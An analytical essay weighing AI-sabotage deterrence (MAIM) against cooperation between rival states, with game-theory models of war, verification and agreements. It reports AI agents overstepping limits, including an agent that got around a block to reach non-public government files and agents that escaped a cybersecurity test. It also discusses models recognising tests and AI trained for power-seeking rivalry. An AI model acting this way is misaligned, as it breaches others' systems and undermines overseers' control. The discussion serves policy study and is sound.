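Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main worry about deterrence is that it could escalate to nuclear war. One way this could happen is if AI projects are hardened until only missiles can stop them. They argue that the danger arises once a single relevant state loses its milder options or can no longer do enough damage with them, even if some projects remain vulnerable. They add that cyberattacks have rarely had a large and precisely targeted effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

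Whether the regime stays peaceful could therefore depend on the least capable rival. A state with excellent hackers can wait to see whether covert sabotage works, but one with poor hackers and a large nuclear arsenal has fewer options. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

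A state could also attack by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep its threats believable, the government considers firing missiles at the site. Such errors are easy to make because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, analysts cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and their assessments are often far off.

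In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false intelligence report identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN reporting described in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the material. Military aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the error. Feng writes for *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, but the American outlet Engadget also covered the story in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026). Both accounts rely on CNN's sources.

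Reviewers caught the mistake in time, and the target was a ship. A false belief about an AI data centre could be harder to correct, because a satellite cannot see what the chips inside are computing, whereas a boarding party can look inside a ship's hold. If the attackers used missiles, they would learn of their mistake only after destroying the site.

MAIM also works only if the leaders involved believe in it. A government will hold back only if it expects sabotage or war if it pushes ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this expectation depends largely on whether it thinks its rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a path to domination. They recall a saying associated with the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

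President Trump's remarks illustrate how a leader might accept only part of this view. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that he told a technology summit in September 2026 that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", though he also said that "we have to be careful". Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming that whoever wins AI wins. A president who believed both would expect to gain a great deal by pressing on and would see little danger of losing control of AI. He might still hold back if he expected China to resist American domination by force. But he would have to work out that China took winning as seriously as he did, and that it would act on its fear of American domination.

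### Preventive war and promises nobody believes

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained why states may fight even when both would prefer a settlement. War destroys things both sides value, so some division of what they want would usually leave each better off than fighting. But a state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to respect that division later. A rival that foresees this may choose to fight before the balance of power shifts. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

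For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each can then expect 30 from a war (half of 100, minus 20), so a settlement that gave the first state 40 and the second 60 would leave both better off. But if the second state will soon have a superintelligence, it will be able to take everything. The first state therefore fights now rather than risk getting nothing later, although both would have preferred a settlement that lasted.

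If war did 60 worth of damage to each side, the first state would lose 10 on balance by fighting, so it would do better to submit. This is one reason to doubt that nuclear powers would fight a preventive war over AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they suspect a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which is also when MAIM's main redline would be crossed.

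Sabotage could reduce this danger while it works, because it gives the weaker state a less destructive way than war to prevent the shift in power. But it does not solve the commitment problem. The stronger state still cannot prove that it would use a superintelligence peacefully, so its rivals have to keep the project vulnerable indefinitely. If they lose the ability to sabotage it, they again have a reason for war, and the years of sabotage may have made each side more suspicious of the other.

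### When an accident looks like an attack

Escalation can also begin without a decision by any government. In 2026 several AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. In June an OpenAI agent on what the company described as a routine research task gained access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* reports the prime minister's account that the agent hit a block, looked for ways around it and reached non-public files. Investigators had found no evidence that it obtained personal information. Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, calls it arguably the first breach of a government network by an AI system.

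Conger and Kim (2026) report in *OpenAI's AI tried breaching 4 other targets, without prompting* that OpenAI's technology hacked or tried to hack government and university websites in at least four more incidents that May and June. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed in July. DT Next's *Loss of control* recounts that the company reported a sophisticated cyberattack to the FBI, though it suspected something unusual. The attackers turned out to be AI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test and roamed the internet unnoticed for days.

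None of these incidents led to a military crisis. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. When asked whether another state was behind the breach, the prime minister said that nothing suggested a foreign actor. He could say this only because OpenAI had told his government what had happened. It did so on 10 September, about three months after the breach, having learned of it only in August. A government that suspected the start of a campaign against its AI industry would be unlikely to wait that long to respond.

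Some researchers worry about a similar incident between China and the United States. In Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, asks what would happen if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse, and the two governments could not convince each other that no one had ordered it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says in the same article that the danger grows as trust declines, because people would not know whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had acted deliberately. Yang and Zhang write in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI World War") that repeated interaction might encourage both countries to show restraint, but they warn that ambiguity about intent could also provoke retaliation or give cover to a deliberate attacker.

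A policy of sabotage would make it harder to tell whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack. Suppose a country's AI laboratories suffer ten intrusions a year, nine of them accidental and one caused by a rival's sabotage. A government that blamed the rival every time would be wrong nine times out of ten, so it would have good reason to investigate first. If deterrence led the rival to carry out nine acts of sabotage a year, the same government would be right half the time and would have more reason to treat every intrusion as an attack, including the nine accidents.

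Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that MAIM can deter a developer that doesn't know who would sabotage its project. But a government that has just suffered an intrusion needs to know who was responsible, and whether they meant it, to avoid retaliating against the wrong country or for the wrong reason. Covert sabotage is useful partly because the victim cannot be sure of either. Keeping the lower rungs of the escalation ladder secret could therefore lead a government to make a dangerous mistake when an AI agent gets loose.

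### Whether any race would bring the same dangers

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics often blame MAIM for problems that any race for superintelligence would have. They agree that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could provoke a premature attack, and that sudden breakthroughs could catch states unprepared. But they argue that states would face these conditions, and have the same motives for sabotage, even if no one had proposed a deterrence regime. They say MAIM makes the situation safer by getting governments to discuss redlines, agree on limited responses and open their projects to some inspection.

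This reply is strong when the alternative is racing, because a state in an unregulated race could misread a data centre, mistake a stray AI agent for an enemy or start a preventive war. A race might also weaken nuclear deterrence sooner than slower development would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention swarms of autonomous weapons that could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear threshold, and automated decisions that would leave leaders less time to calm a crisis. They also cite experiments in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation, which suggests that the models may be poor advisers in such a crisis.

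Even so, the comparison is not settled, partly because the risks last for different lengths of time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, and step risks, which come with a particular transition. War under a deterrence regime is mostly a state risk. If the chance of war were 2% a year, a purely illustrative figure, it would be about 8% over a delay of 4.2 years. A race might be more dangerous in any given year but end sooner, and people would be less prepared for the transition from human control to superintelligence.

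The reply does not work as an argument against cooperation without threats of sabotage. Two states that had agreed on limits and had no programme of attacks on each other's laboratories would have less reason to interpret an intrusion as sabotage, to harden their projects, or to fear that a rival would destroy them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider limited, agreed verification and enforcement unlikely to raise the chance of military escalation, and they think cooperation could reduce it by building trust. Hendrycks and Khoja nearly concede this when they write that escalation is unavoidable among rational states "if cooperative measures are not implemented".

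They would answer that this kind of cooperation is unavailable, because wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. If so, a government that refuses to threaten sabotage may end up in a race anyway, and it should count the dangers of that race against its policy. But this argument is about how likely cooperation is to succeed without threats. It gives no reason to think that successful cooperation would carry the same risk of war as a regime of expected sabotage.

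### AI systems built for rivalry

Deterrence could also make the AI systems themselves more dangerous, a concern Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from Peter Kuhn's essay *Children of War* (2025). A state may find that its best AI systems are the most effective way to deter its rivals. It would then want those systems to strongly favour its own side, watch for signs that a rival is racing ahead and push back by every method short of open escalation. The state would therefore be training its most capable AI to work against a large number of humans.

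Such training could encourage power-seeking, the tendency to gain resources and influence that is central to fears of AI takeover. More power helps a system prevail over a strong adversary, whatever its other goals are, so its designers have a reason to reward it for gaining it. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar pressure in international politics generally. States are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests, and states that do not put power first may lose influence to those that do. The researchers warn that this could end in catastrophe even if every system did what its government wanted.

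Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that states would train AI to favour them anyway, so it is unclear how much worse deterrence would make matters. This is a fair answer about loyalty, since an American negotiating system would presumably favour the United States with or without MAIM. But sabotage also requires specific skills, such as entering protected networks, avoiding detection and concealing who is responsible, which would be especially dangerous in a misaligned system. Military and intelligence agencies already have uses for these skills, but deterrence would give states another reason to develop them in their most advanced models and to keep improving them for as long as the regime lasted.

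The answer also has the same limit as Hendrycks and Khoja's reply about war. It shows that racing would produce partisan AI too, but not that cooperation would. One form of cooperation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list is joint work on how to align AI with human values, perhaps including minimal standards that every state's systems would have to meet. Rivals who agreed on such standards would still build AI for their own purposes, but they could rule out some of the most dangerous kinds of training.

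The strength of this effect is conjecture, since the argument rests on incentives and not on experiments that compare systems trained for rivalry with others. The main benefit of delay is that researchers have more years to improve alignment techniques, but a longer regime also gives states more years to train AI against one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the net effect on misalignment is unclear. They leave to future research whether MAIM would concentrate power so much that a small group could use AI to take over its own country.

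## How cooperation could speed up solutions

A delay in AI development reduces risk only if people use it to solve problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to improve the chance of solving them "per unit of time". They list several things rivals could do together but say little about how much each would speed up the work.

Sharing results is the simplest way to save time. Suppose two rival countries each make one unit of progress on AI safety a year, and half of what each discovers duplicates the other's findings. If they keep their results secret, each ends the year with one unit. If they share everything, each has one and a half, and if they also divide the questions beforehand, each has two. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers already publish much of their safety work. Cooperation would add most where they don't publish, for instance on security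 incidents, tests of unreleased models and companies' internal methods.

A state can have selfish reasons to share its work on AI safety. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, notes that a developer's ability to build AI safely depends partly on public research and common tools for assessing risk. A state that improves these makes its rivals' systems less likely to escape control, which also protects its own citizens.

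Common tests would also save work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if countries test AI systems in compatible ways, each can build on the others' results. This would help especially with tests in many languages, which need people who know different cultures. The paper also suggests that states could share a computing cluster, because some safety experiments need a lot of computing power. But joint projects can be slow. The paper acknowledges that ITER, a fusion experiment that several rival powers fund together, has fallen nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it.

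The largest gain might come from moving labour to safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fierce competition leads developers to assign most of their people and AI systems to improving capabilities or fending off rivals. Suppose 5% of the work at frontier developers concerns safety. Moving another 5% of the total to safety would double the effort there and cut other work by only about a twentieth. Safety progress would probably increase by less than that, since the newcomers would have less experience and others would already be working on the best ideas.

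Sharing results would not bring about this shift by itself. A company that fears losing its lead won't reassign its engineers just because it has received useful papers from abroad. It would want to know that its rivals were doing the same, and providing that assurance requires a more demanding kind of cooperation.

### Solutions that no state can reach alone

Some social solutions are impossible without cooperation. An agreement that removes the motive for preventive war, for example, needs at least two parties. Deterrence provides more time to reach such solutions, but that time does not help if rivals refuse to cooperate.

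Other measures help if one state adopts them but help much more if many do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from 13 countries, recommends worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders to make biological weapons harder to produce. If only some countries screen orders, an attacker can buy from a supplier in another. The agenda also calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, so that when one country is attacked, the others are warned.

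Social solutions also need transparency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that developers in a race have reason to keep their work secret so that competitors can't copy their ideas, while voters and legislators need to know what companies are building before they can decide what to allow. Cooperation would weaken this reason for secrecy but would not guarantee openness, since two governments could exchange information about their AI projects and still keep it from the public.

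AI might speed up some of the public deliberation that social solutions need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can help people with different political views find common ground, though they doubt that better machine learning could accomplish most of what is needed.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) finds that no existing framework in international law addresses the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, directly confronts it. The paper argues that states already have a duty to act, because the right to life and the precautionary principle require them to guard against irreversible harm even when its probability is uncertain. If governments accepted this argument, they could negotiate over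 how to meet the duty instead of whether they had one. But lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, and a government that wants to race ahead on AI could easily exploit the dispute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes reaching a treaty in stages. American and Chinese officials would first set up secure channels and exchange information while researchers build prototypes for verification. The two countries and others would then make commitments on safety and development, invest in shared research facilities, and finally formalize their cooperation in an agreement. If the later stages depend on the earlier ones, states that begin with modest exchanges will need less time to reach a treaty once they want one.

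### What rivals could safely work on

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on technical safety research. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make AI more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Joint work could also help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

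Bucknall and colleagues then assess four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Why rivals might cooperate on it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | They confirm claims about AI systems, usually without improving the systems | Inspectors could learn about hardware or security, and a partner could hide a flaw that lets it cheat later |
| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what all parties already know | States could shape the standards to favour their own companies |
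| Infrastructure | Shared software and computers make research in different countries compatible | The same tools could serve capability research, and a partner could tamper with them |
| Evaluations | They measure AI systems instead of improving them | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities could help a rival, and some tests would reveal secrets |

They consider verification and protocols less difficult than the other two areas, but they don't advise against work on those. The case for verification is that it can confirm something a state has already declared. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used probably wouldn't teach anyone how to train a better model. States can also agree in advance on what an inspection may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified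 sensors of a fixed resolution.

Verification can create security risks. Designing a tamper-proof device for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and an inspector who counts them may notice how the building is guarded. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws, which would make it hard for a partner to hide a backdoor. Joint development has an advantage specific to verification tools, because a state is more likely to trust one that it helped build.

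This assessment compares the risks of cooperation and leaves its benefits to later research, so the areas it favours may not be those that would most speed up technical safety work. Methods for counting chips don't make models obey their users, and protocols that record common knowledge spread good practice without adding new findings. New methods for aligning powerful models could save far more time, but developers would probably guard them more closely because they may also improve products. The safest cooperation may therefore contribute more to treaties and the adoption of known methods than to the pace of alignment research.

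Experience with nuclear safety suggests a similar difficulty. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that these devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. Alignment methods that depend on the details of how a company trains its models would seem to require the same.

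### Joint work in 2026

Scientists from rival countries still work together in 2026, and much of their most visible joint work concerns what to study. The Singapore agenda grew out of a meeting in May and appeared in July. Its more than 100 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They divide research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling those systems after release, and making society more resilient to failures and misuse. They made resilience a separate category in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

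The meeting also produced ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it. The main report recommends work on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without disclosing trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues favour a similar approach.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Singapore contributors collaborated on a document, but each country and company must still carry out the research it recommends. Their agenda could reduce duplicated work if funders and laboratories follow it. It does not give American and Chinese researchers a shared laboratory or access to each other's models.

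Wider use of known solutions may matter more than faster discovery of new ones. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and better methods will not be enough unless companies have stronger reasons to use them. Progress per year should therefore include the spread of known solutions, which depends on regulation and commercial incentives as well as research.

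Individual researchers cooperate more closely. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

That cooperation is vulnerable to politics. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes how the United States cooled research relations with China and used the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, to investigate Chinese scientists working in America. The study notes that many people want closer ties because cross-border collaboration produces high-quality science, but the quality may instead reflect that good researchers find foreign partners more easily. It also finds that Britain and Germany have integrated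 their AI research with that of the United States but not with China's, so they may be poorly placed to carry findings between the two if direct ties break down.

### Whether safety research needs stronger systems

Cooperation cannot speed up safety research much if researchers have run out of useful things to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge two arguments for racing, that alignment researchers need stronger systems and that such systems could do alignment research themselves. If researchers do need stronger systems, each year of a halt in frontier development might produce less safety progress than the year before.

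Models' ability to recognise tests gives the objection some support. The Singapore contributors report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, concluded that it could not offer reliable evidence of the alignment of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 because the model so often mentioned that it might be undergoing a test. Researchers could have anticipated this problem, but they could hardly have studied it properly in models too weak to notice a test.

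In reply, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a toy model by Carlsmith. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful AI it could build safely. Development is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. Three things help to keep it there:

- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation measures where the frontier and the limit of the range are.
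- Capability restraint stops or steers development before the frontier crosses that limit.

Carlsmith compares developing frontier AI to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered with slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers need a torch to see the slime and a lamp to melt it, but they also have to be able to stand still until the way is clear.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that much safety research is of little use without restraint. Many researchers test models for dangerous abilities or hidden objectives, but a warning helps little if competition prevents the developer from acting on it. Methods for controlling a model that may be misaligned work only up to a certain level of capability, so developers have to be able to stop before they reach it.

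A halt can help even if it slows safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability frontier is at 10 and the safety range extends to 12, a margin of 2. If the frontier advances by 3 a year and the range by 2, both reach 16 after two years and the margin is gone. If a halt keeps the frontier at 10 and cuts safety progress by half, to 1 a year, the range reaches 14 in the same two years and the margin grows to 4.

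The reply is therefore a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a long halt is the best use of time. To build superintelligence safely, developers must eventually extend the safety range to cover it. If research on today's systems can extend the range only to 15, say, a twenty-year halt achieves little more than a five-year one. Developers would then do better to advance in small steps, stopping to study each new level before moving on. This approach depends more on cooperation than a simple halt does, because rivals would have to agree on the size of the steps and on who may take them.

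In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts that AI could do most future alignment research, but points out that how much time the AI had would still matter. He also thinks restraint is difficult partly because it has to leave room for the alignment research it is meant to protect. A ban on all frontier work would be easier to describe than a rule with exceptions for safety, but less alignment research would get done during the delay.

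### When time and speed reinforce each other

The simplest model of the hypothesis multiplies speed by time. Let *r* be progress towards solutions per year and *T* the number of years before dangerous AI arrives. Total progress is then

*S* = *r* × *T*

Suppose, for illustration only, that *r* starts at 1 and *T* at 3, that cooperation would raise *r* to 1.5, and that deterrence would raise *T* to 6.

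| | Three years | Six years |
|---|---|---|
| Without cooperation (*r* = 1) | 3 | 6 |
| With cooperation (*r* = 1.5) | 4.5 | 9 |

In this model, cooperation alone adds 1.5 units and deterrence alone adds 3, but together they add 6, because cooperation also speeds up work during the extra years that deterrence provides. The two are complements whatever the numbers, as long as neither reduces what the other provides.

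Extra years still add more progress with cooperation than without it, even if research at a halted frontier becomes less productive. Suppose each year yields only 70% as much progress as the year before. Without cooperation, three years then produce 2.2 units of progress and six years produce 2.9, so doubling the time increases progress by only about a third. With cooperation, the figures are 3.3 and 4.4.

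Progress matters because it raises the chance of having adequate solutions in time, and that chance cannot exceed 100%. A common way to represent this is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*kS*)

where *P* is the chance of success and *k* measures how much each unit of progress helps. Every unit removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure, so early progress raises *P* more than later progress does.

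Time and speed are no longer always complements in this version. A small amount of extra time raises *P* at the rate *kre*^(−*kS*). Differentiating this rate with respect to *r* shows how the value of time changes as research becomes faster:

*k*(1 − *kS*)*e*^(−*kS*)

The result is positive only while *kS* is below 1, which means *P* is below 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. Above that level, time and speed are substitutes. Faster research makes each extra year more productive, but it also makes people more likely to find a solution before the extra years begin, and this second effect is now larger.

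The next table shows the formula's results for the four amounts of progress above, for a hard problem (*k* = 0.1) and an easier one (*k* = 0.3).

| | Chance after three years | Chance after six years | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, without cooperation | 26% | 45% | 19 points |
| Hard problem, with cooperation | 36% | 59% | 23 points |
| Easier problem, without cooperation | 59% | 83% | 24 points |
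| Easier problem, with cooperation | 74% | 93% | 19 points |

Cooperation makes the extra time gained through deterrence more valuable when the problem is hard and less valuable when it is easier. Even when the problem is easier, using both gives the best chance of success, but a government that has secured cooperation has less reason to accept the dangers of deterrence.

The 63% threshold is exact only for small changes. If *k* is 0.2, the chance of success starts at only 45%, but extra time adds 24.8 percentage points without cooperation and 24.1 with it, so time and cooperation are already weak substitutes. The formula also assumes that one solution is enough. If success required two independent solutions, such as an alignment method and a treaty, each with chance *P*, the threshold would be an overall chance of about 58%. Reaching it would take roughly 45% more progress than reaching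 the one-solution threshold, so time and speed would remain complements for longer.

The hypothesis is therefore most plausible to people who think the problems are hard and far from solved. Those who think adequate solutions will arrive in time anyway should expect less benefit from combining deterrence and cooperation.

### Agreed slowdowns as a source of time

Cooperation could also provide time, although in the hypothesis deterrence does this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves say that states could agree not to build AGI if the risks seemed too high. Carlsmith lists a global pause and MAIM as possible milestones on the way to safe AI, and both work by restraining capabilities.

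A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down to work on safety, but only while its lead lasts. An agreement among all the leading developers could last longer. It could also set out in advance when limits would loosen and what research could continue, whereas a state that relies on threats has to leave its rivals guessing about much of this.

Such an agreement may be easier to reach than it seems. Carlsmith imagines a race in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate.

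Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the same kind of game, in which each country gets a payoff of 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. They warn against relying on more than the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold means little. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever its rival does.

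Carlsmith supports preparing for restraint but has serious worries about an international slowdown, which could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or let authoritarian states gain ground. A slowdown could also end in a sudden jump in capabilities, as could a halt under deterrence.

If cooperation does buy time, it can make deterrence less valuable even in the simplest model. Suppose an agreed slowdown extends the original three years to five, while *r* rises to 1.5 as before. Total progress is then 7.5. Suppose also that deterrence can extend the period to six years at most, with or without an agreement, because hidden projects using better algorithms would succeed by then. Deterrence and cooperation are then substitutes, because adding deterrence to cooperation raises progress from 7.5 to 9, a gain of 1.5, while deterrence alone would have raised it from 3 to 6, a gain of 3.

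With these numbers, that happens once the agreement provides more than one year of delay. The result would be different if the delays added up, so that an agreement lasting two years and a deterrence regime lasting three gave five years of delay. They could add up if states turned to threats only after an agreement had collapsed. But if both operated at once, their delays would probably overlap, because they would mostly restrain the same large projects and neither would do much to stop small ones.

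## How deterrence and cooperation can support each other

Threats of sabotage and agreed limits may restrain many of the same projects, but a state might still need one to make the other work. A threat could bring a reluctant rival to the negotiating table and discourage it from cheating afterwards. An agreement could help states tell dangerous projects from harmless ones and reassure a rival that it will be safe if it complies. Each of these effects depends on conditions that may not hold.

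### Leverage for inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason. They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because it gives states that reason. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage threatening AI projects will want to show them that its own projects are harmless.

The threat of attack gives a country more reason to accept inspections when an attack is more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values its AI programme at 100, and there is a 20% chance that a rival will mistake the programme for a bid for superintelligence and destroy it. Inspections that cut this chance to 5% are worth 15 to the country, so it should accept them if it values the lost secrets and inconvenience at less than 15. If the chance of an attack were only 4% and inspections cut it to 1%, they would be worth 3, and the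 country would probably refuse.

A threatened country can also protect itself in other ways. If it could reduce the risk to 5% by moving its chips underground at a cost of 8, while inspections cost 10, it would move the chips. Threats therefore lead to inspections only where concealment and protection are expensive, as Hendrycks and Khoja think they are now. A country that is secretly racing would refuse inspections because they would expose it. But refusal would be an unreliable warning sign, since an honest government may also want to keep foreigners away from its military and commercial secrets.

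States can also make inspections attractive without threats. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models two states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries. They then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Restraint is feasible only if the state that finds transparency more burdensome will accept it. The paper suggests reducing that burden through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms. In the example above, this would work as well as a stronger threat and carry no risk of war.

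Threats have one advantage over such offers. Sytsma and Moon find that two states that would both prefer restraint can still remain opaque if one doubts that the other will make its actions verifiable. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to open its projects whatever its rival does. But this is so far only an argument about incentives, and Hendrycks and Khoja give no example of a government that opened its AI projects because of a threat of sabotage.

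### Why deep agreements need enforcement

Governments keep most of their treaties even though they rarely punish one another for breaking them. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against concluding from this that enforcement hardly matters. States may comply because they mostly sign treaties that ask little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A state can usually gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement while others comply, so a deeper agreement needs a stronger punishment to hold.

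An exchange of safety-testing methods is shallow by this measure, because most developers want good tests anyway. A halt to fully autonomous AI research would be very deep. A good record of compliance with shallow agreements would therefore be weak evidence that states would keep a deep one.

A simple repeated game shows how depth matters. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both keep an agreement. If one breaks it, that state gains *T* in the first year, after which the agreement collapses and each state gains 2 a year. Let δ be the chance that the game continues for another year. Keeping the agreement pays if

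3/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 2). For a shallow agreement with *T* = 4, a 50% chance of another year is enough. For a deep one with *T* = 10, the chance has to be at least 87.5%.

The arrival of AGI could end this game, because a state that built it first might no longer care about losing the agreement. If both states see a 20% chance of AGI within the year, δ is 0.8, so the shallow agreement survives and the deep one fails. Sytsma and Moon similarly conclude that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because there is less time left to punish cheating.

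Sabotage can help because it takes away the gain from cheating instead of punishing it later. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the cheating state with nothing in the first year. With δ at 0.8, the deep agreement then holds if sabotage has at least a 30% chance of success. If the chance of AGI within the year rises to 50%, the required chance of success rises to 60%. Both figures are well below the 90% that a threat alone would need in an earlier example, where holding back was worth nothing. The agreement gives each state something to lose, so a less reliable threat can be enough. This is probably the clearest way cooperation could strengthen deterrence.

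Dependable enforcement can also make an agreement harder to reach. James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), described cooperation as bargaining over terms and then enforcing them. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time find enforcement easier, because a state that cheats has more future benefits to lose. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because those terms will bind them for longer.

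An enforceable limit on AI would raise this problem sharply because it could preserve one country's lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. China might accept a loosely enforced agreement that it expected to outgrow, but reject a strictly enforced one with the same limits. A threat of sabotage could shorten the negotiations by making delay risky, but if only one state could carry it out, that state would have reason to demand more. American negotiators who wanted strong enforcement might therefore have to offer China a way to catch up or a share of AI's benefits.

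### Whether sanctions could replace sabotage

Economic pressure might enforce an agreement with less risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe sanctions as a baseline, but they think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond even to small violations. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" of trade to encourage a mutual deal. This threat might provide both leverage for inspections and a penalty for cheating.

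In the repeated game, suppose sanctions remove the 2 a year that a cheat would otherwise gain after the agreement collapsed. The deep agreement then holds if the game has at least a 70% chance of continuing for another year, down from 87.5% without sanctions. Sanctions would therefore be enough if the chance of AGI within the year were 20%, but at 50% they would have to leave the cheat losing 4 a year. Sanctions deter cheating mainly by making a state's later years worse, so they deter less when the state expects AGI to transform its future soon.

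A country that cheats may also care less about losing trade if it expects AGI to make it rich. Patell and Guest observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that sums of money that seem large today could be trivial to a country whose economy powerful AI had transformed. Chip restrictions are more promising because they limit what a cheating country can build as well as what it can earn, but they have little immediate effect if it already has the chips it needs.

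States could impose sanctions faster if they agreed on them in advance. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A country could not protect Iran by vetoing the sanctions. A similar rule for AI would shorten the delay between detecting a breach and responding to it, though it would also make a false accusation more dangerous.

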